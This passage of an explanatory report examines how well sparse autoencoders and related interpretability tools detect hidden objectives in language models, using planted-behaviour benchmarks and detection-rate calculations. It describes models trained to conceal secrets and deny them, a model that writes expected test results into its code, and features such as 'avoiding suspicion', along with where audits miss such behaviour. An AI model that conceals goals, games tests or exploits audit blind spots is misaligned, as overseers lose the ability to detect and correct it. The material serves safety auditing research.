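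The change in the model's own outputs is stronger evidence than the graphs alone. But the researchers already knew the objective, and the transcoder's training text included the invented research, which gave it many examples to learn the feature from. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has neither advantage.

In their wider study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They expect that finding no problem would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they could easily have missed one.

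### Features in developers' system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) covers how internal representations changed during training. It also covers what happened when researchers suppressed representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

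In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported monitoring the model's activations at large scale, using transcripts from reinforcement learning. The card also analyzes overly aggressive actions and the role of "transgressive action" features in them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, adds that the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and that researchers used gradients to pick out influential features. The labels on these features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, also mentions interpretability analyses in connection with reckless or destructive actions.

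Some of this work uses features to investigate behaviour that researchers could already see. That is a reasonable use, but it can't show how often a search for unknown problems would succeed. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many problems there were to find, and nobody knows that for a newly trained model.

### Benchmarks with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with known problems. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and made four versions of each. Two versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and two learned it from sample conversations. In each pair, one version then received mild training against confessing and the other received strict training. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned every model in 16 separate runs with each tool. It submitted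 ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most helpful tools didn't read activations. One had a second language model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0 per cent. Success was 53.2 per cent with a similar tool that made the target write the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent with one that made it continue a prewritten start of an answer.

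The SAE tool listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts, after a language model had filtered out positions where the features shared no theme. It gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the mild training. On models with the strict training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

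The SAE clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. Even here, the agent succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with two of the prompting tools (15 runs each).

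Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent followed it with generic questions about puzzles and code. The audit failed because the agent used the clue poorly, so a more capable agent might do better with the same features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a way to turn activations into text, concedes that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

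Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, obtained similar results with smaller secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and a third answered as if the user were a particular gender. All had learned to deny their secrets. SAE features helped a small auditing model guess the secret in most settings, but making the target model continue a sentence such as "My secret is:" worked better, with success rates above 90 per cent for the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

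Their explanation for the gap applies to any tool that reads activations. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. The auditor therefore has to find a prompt that requires the model to use it.

The method of choosing features matters too. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature by

average activation × log(1 ÷ share of tokens on which it is active)

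This formula removes features that are active everywhere, since log 1 is zero. It could also remove an important one. The feature that Lindsey and colleagues found was active in every chat, so it might rank low if an auditor measured its frequency on chats. Measured on ordinary text, where it is rare, it would rank much higher. (This is an inference from the formula. Neither study tested it.)

### Testing for a concept known in advance

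In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, comparing the features with a linear probe on the full activation. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers also tested both methods on other datasets with new jailbreaks to see how well each handled unfamiliar prompts.

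Each method's score is its probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on new ones. Single features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the SAE on chats closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

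The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. The reconstructions had evidently lost information about harmful intent, and tests on familiar prompts barely revealed the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, extended the comparison to 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each question, they chose the best of several classifiers, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance, whether training examples were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Compared directly with an ordinary linear probe, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse on unfamiliar data.

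The study also shows how a weak comparison can make an SAE look better than it is. SAE probes that used only the last token outperformed the other methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they outperformed the other methods on 19.6 per cent of a smaller selection of datasets. This fell to 8.7 per cent once the other methods could use every token too.

A feature labeled "living rooms" shows how a label can mislead an auditor. The feature identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored only 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. An auditor who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that a French text didn't mention a living room.

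Researchers dispute how much these results count against SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not perform best in such comparisons, because a classifier doesn't necessarily generalise better when it depends on only a few concepts. Another participant in the exchange suggested that the network's concept may differ slightly from the one in the human labels, and that predicting whether the model will refuse would be a fairer test. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that auditors need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

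For monitoring, Nanda's reply seems right, since a developer who can train a nearly perfect probe has little reason to use a worse detector. The results are weaker evidence about whether SAE features correspond to units the network uses. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs for exploration. They had learned from a feature for question marks that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, and they then corrected this flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws.

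### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that the negative results concern tasks in which someone names a concept first and then detects it or acts on it, and that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has named in advance. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can look for SAE features that predict clicks, describe them in words, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

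The researcher can then test each hypothesis without the SAE by labelling headlines directly for the concept. An unreliable feature does little harm here because this check would expose it. The living-room feature would detect its concept poorly in French text, but its English examples would still suggest the right concept.

This distinction explains why a tool can fail as a detector and still be worth using in an audit, but it doesn't show that SAEs discover more than other methods do. In *AuditBench* the agent didn't know the behaviour in advance, so the benchmark tests discovery, and the SAE helped little while several prompting tools helped a lot. Discovery also depends on what the dictionary contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the known features in a test on artificial data.

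### Confirmed findings and empty searches

Suppose a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" leads an auditor to try certain prompts, and the unmodified model then deceives its user. The transcripts prove that the model deceives users on those prompts, even if the feature's label is wrong and the SAE missed most of what the network was doing. To claim that the feature causes the deception, the auditor would also need intervention tests.

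An active feature is an unresolved lead, not a finding, until the auditor can produce the suspected behaviour. For example, one Mythos Preview feature is labelled "rootkit/backdoor", terms for tools that secretly control a computer. It might well be active when a user asks for help removing such a tool.

When a search finds nothing, there are no transcripts to rely on. How much reassurance it gives depends on its *detection rate*, the share of real problems it would have found. Suppose experience suggests that 10 per cent of models like this one have a hidden objective, and confirmation removes every false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the objective. A search that detects 60 per cent of them misses 40 and also finds nothing in the 900 harmless models. The chance that a model with an empty search has a hidden objective is therefore

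40 ÷ (40 + 900) = 4.3 per cent

With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the search misses only 5, and the chance is 5 ÷ 905, or 0.6 per cent. In general, for a starting probability p and a detection rate d, the remaining probability is

p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Detection rates from *AuditBench* show what this means for current tools:

| Search | Detection rate | Chance left after finding nothing |
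|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | 10% |
| Average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Example above | 60% | 4.3% |
| Best prompting tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Example above | 95% | 0.6% |

The benchmark rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and didn't have to confirm any of them. The starting probability also matters. If it were 50 per cent, a search that finds nothing, with a detection rate of 60 per cent, would lower it only to 29 per cent.

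Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each detect 60 per cent of cases would together miss 16 per cent. If both found nothing, the chance that the behaviour is present would fall from 4.3 per cent after the first search to 1.7 per cent after the second. But if the behaviour has no feature in the dictionary, reading the same features again leaves the chance at 4.3 per cent. A different SAE may not help much, since large and small SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens.

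### What the usual measures imply for the detection rate

For a feature search to succeed, the prompts must make the network use whatever produces the behaviour, the code must contain some sign of it, and the auditor must recognise that sign. If each condition is met 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones are met, the search succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. The usual measures of SAE quality mainly concern the second condition, and none of them converts directly into how often that condition is met.

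An SAE that leaves 10 per cent of the variance unexplained may miss more than 10 per cent of hidden behaviours, because a behaviour can depend on a direction with very little variance. An SAE with a large *reconstruction error* may still have the feature an auditor needs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. The error is more useful for judging how well individual prompts have been searched. If it is unusually large on one prompt, the SAE has failed to capture much of the activation there, and an auditor shouldn't count that prompt as thoroughly searched.

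If the only sign of a behaviour lies in the dark matter, reading features can't detect it, however good the prompts and auditor are. A larger dictionary might recover a missing feature, but part of the dark matter hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow. Nobody knows what share of hidden objectives an SAE would cover. If it were about 60 per cent, the share of London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE covered, an auditor who relied on features could detect no more than that share of hidden objectives.

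Auditors can infer almost nothing about the detection rate for rare behaviour from a low average divergence between the spliced and original models, because a severe error on one token in 100,000 barely changes the average. High divergence is a reason for caution, but the relevant feature may still be intact. A more informative test is to splice the SAE into a model with a planted behaviour and run the prompts that trigger it. If the behaviour disappears, the encoder or the decoder has lost something the behaviour depends on.

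Any measured detection rate applies only to similar models and prompts. When Smith and colleagues tested new jailbreaks, the damage from using reconstructions grew 27-fold. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. If an audited model has had further training since researchers trained the SAE, the SAE has no features for anything new the model learned, and the auditor can only hope that older features reveal it.

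### Planted cases and probes

Since these measures don't give a detection rate, auditors have to estimate it by planting behaviours and counting how many a search finds. The people running the search shouldn't know what the behaviours are, and they should use the same SAE, prompts and time limit as in the real audit.

A handful of successes isn't enough to show that a search has a high detection rate. If a search finds all 14 planted behaviours, its true detection rate could be as low as 81 per cent, since a search with that rate would find all 14 about one time in 20. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 95 per cent takes 59 successes in 59 cases. This calculation assumes that the planted cases are a random sample of the problems that might occur. Repeated searches for the same behaviour don't count as new cases.

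Planted behaviours may also be too easy to find. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated conversations. This constantly biased the models' activations towards the secret word, which made white-box methods look unrealistically effective. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviours planted by narrow training are easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. If so, detection rates from planted cases are too high, and when a search finds nothing, the chance that a hidden behaviour is present is larger than the formula gives.

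Probes on the full activation can fill some of the gaps in a feature list, because they can use information that the SAE leaves out. They also need little enough compute to run continuously. An auditor could use SAE features to discover a suspicious concept, collect examples of it, and then train a probe to detect it on every prompt. Training the same probe on the reconstruction would measure how much information about the concept the SAE loses, and training it on the error alone would show whether the error contains that information.

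But a probe needs labelled examples, and sometimes no available data separates the concept from a similar one. Marks gives the example of a model whose answers may reflect either what it believes is correct or what the people it is answering believe is correct. If the two agree in all the labelled data, a probe can't learn the difference. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases like this, where a feature for the right concept might help even though nobody could train a probe for it.

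### What an audit report should state

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A report can guard against this by giving readers what they need to judge an empty search. For an audit with SAEs or transcoders, that would include:

- the exact version of the model, the layers that the tools covered, and the model and data that researchers used to train them;
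- the behaviours that the auditors looked for, and the number and type of prompts;
- L0, unexplained variance and output divergence on *those* prompts, with the worst cases as well as the averages;
- how the auditors chose which features to read, and how many active features they never examined;
- what became of every suspicious feature, including the leads that nobody could confirm or rule out;
- for attribution graphs, the share of prompts that gave a usable explanation, the influence of error terms, and whether the attention patterns were frozen;
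- the detection rate for each type of planted case, the number of cases, and how well plain questioning did on the same ones.

Suppose an audit finds nothing, and the same search detected 24 of 40 planted behaviours. The estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent lower confidence bound of about 46 per cent. If the probability of a hidden objective was 10 per cent before the audit, it falls to 4.3 per cent at the first rate and 5.7 per cent at the second. The report could then state that the search lowers the probability from 10 per cent to roughly 4 to 6 per cent, provided that real objectives are no harder to find than the planted behaviours, but it couldn't rule out a hidden objective.
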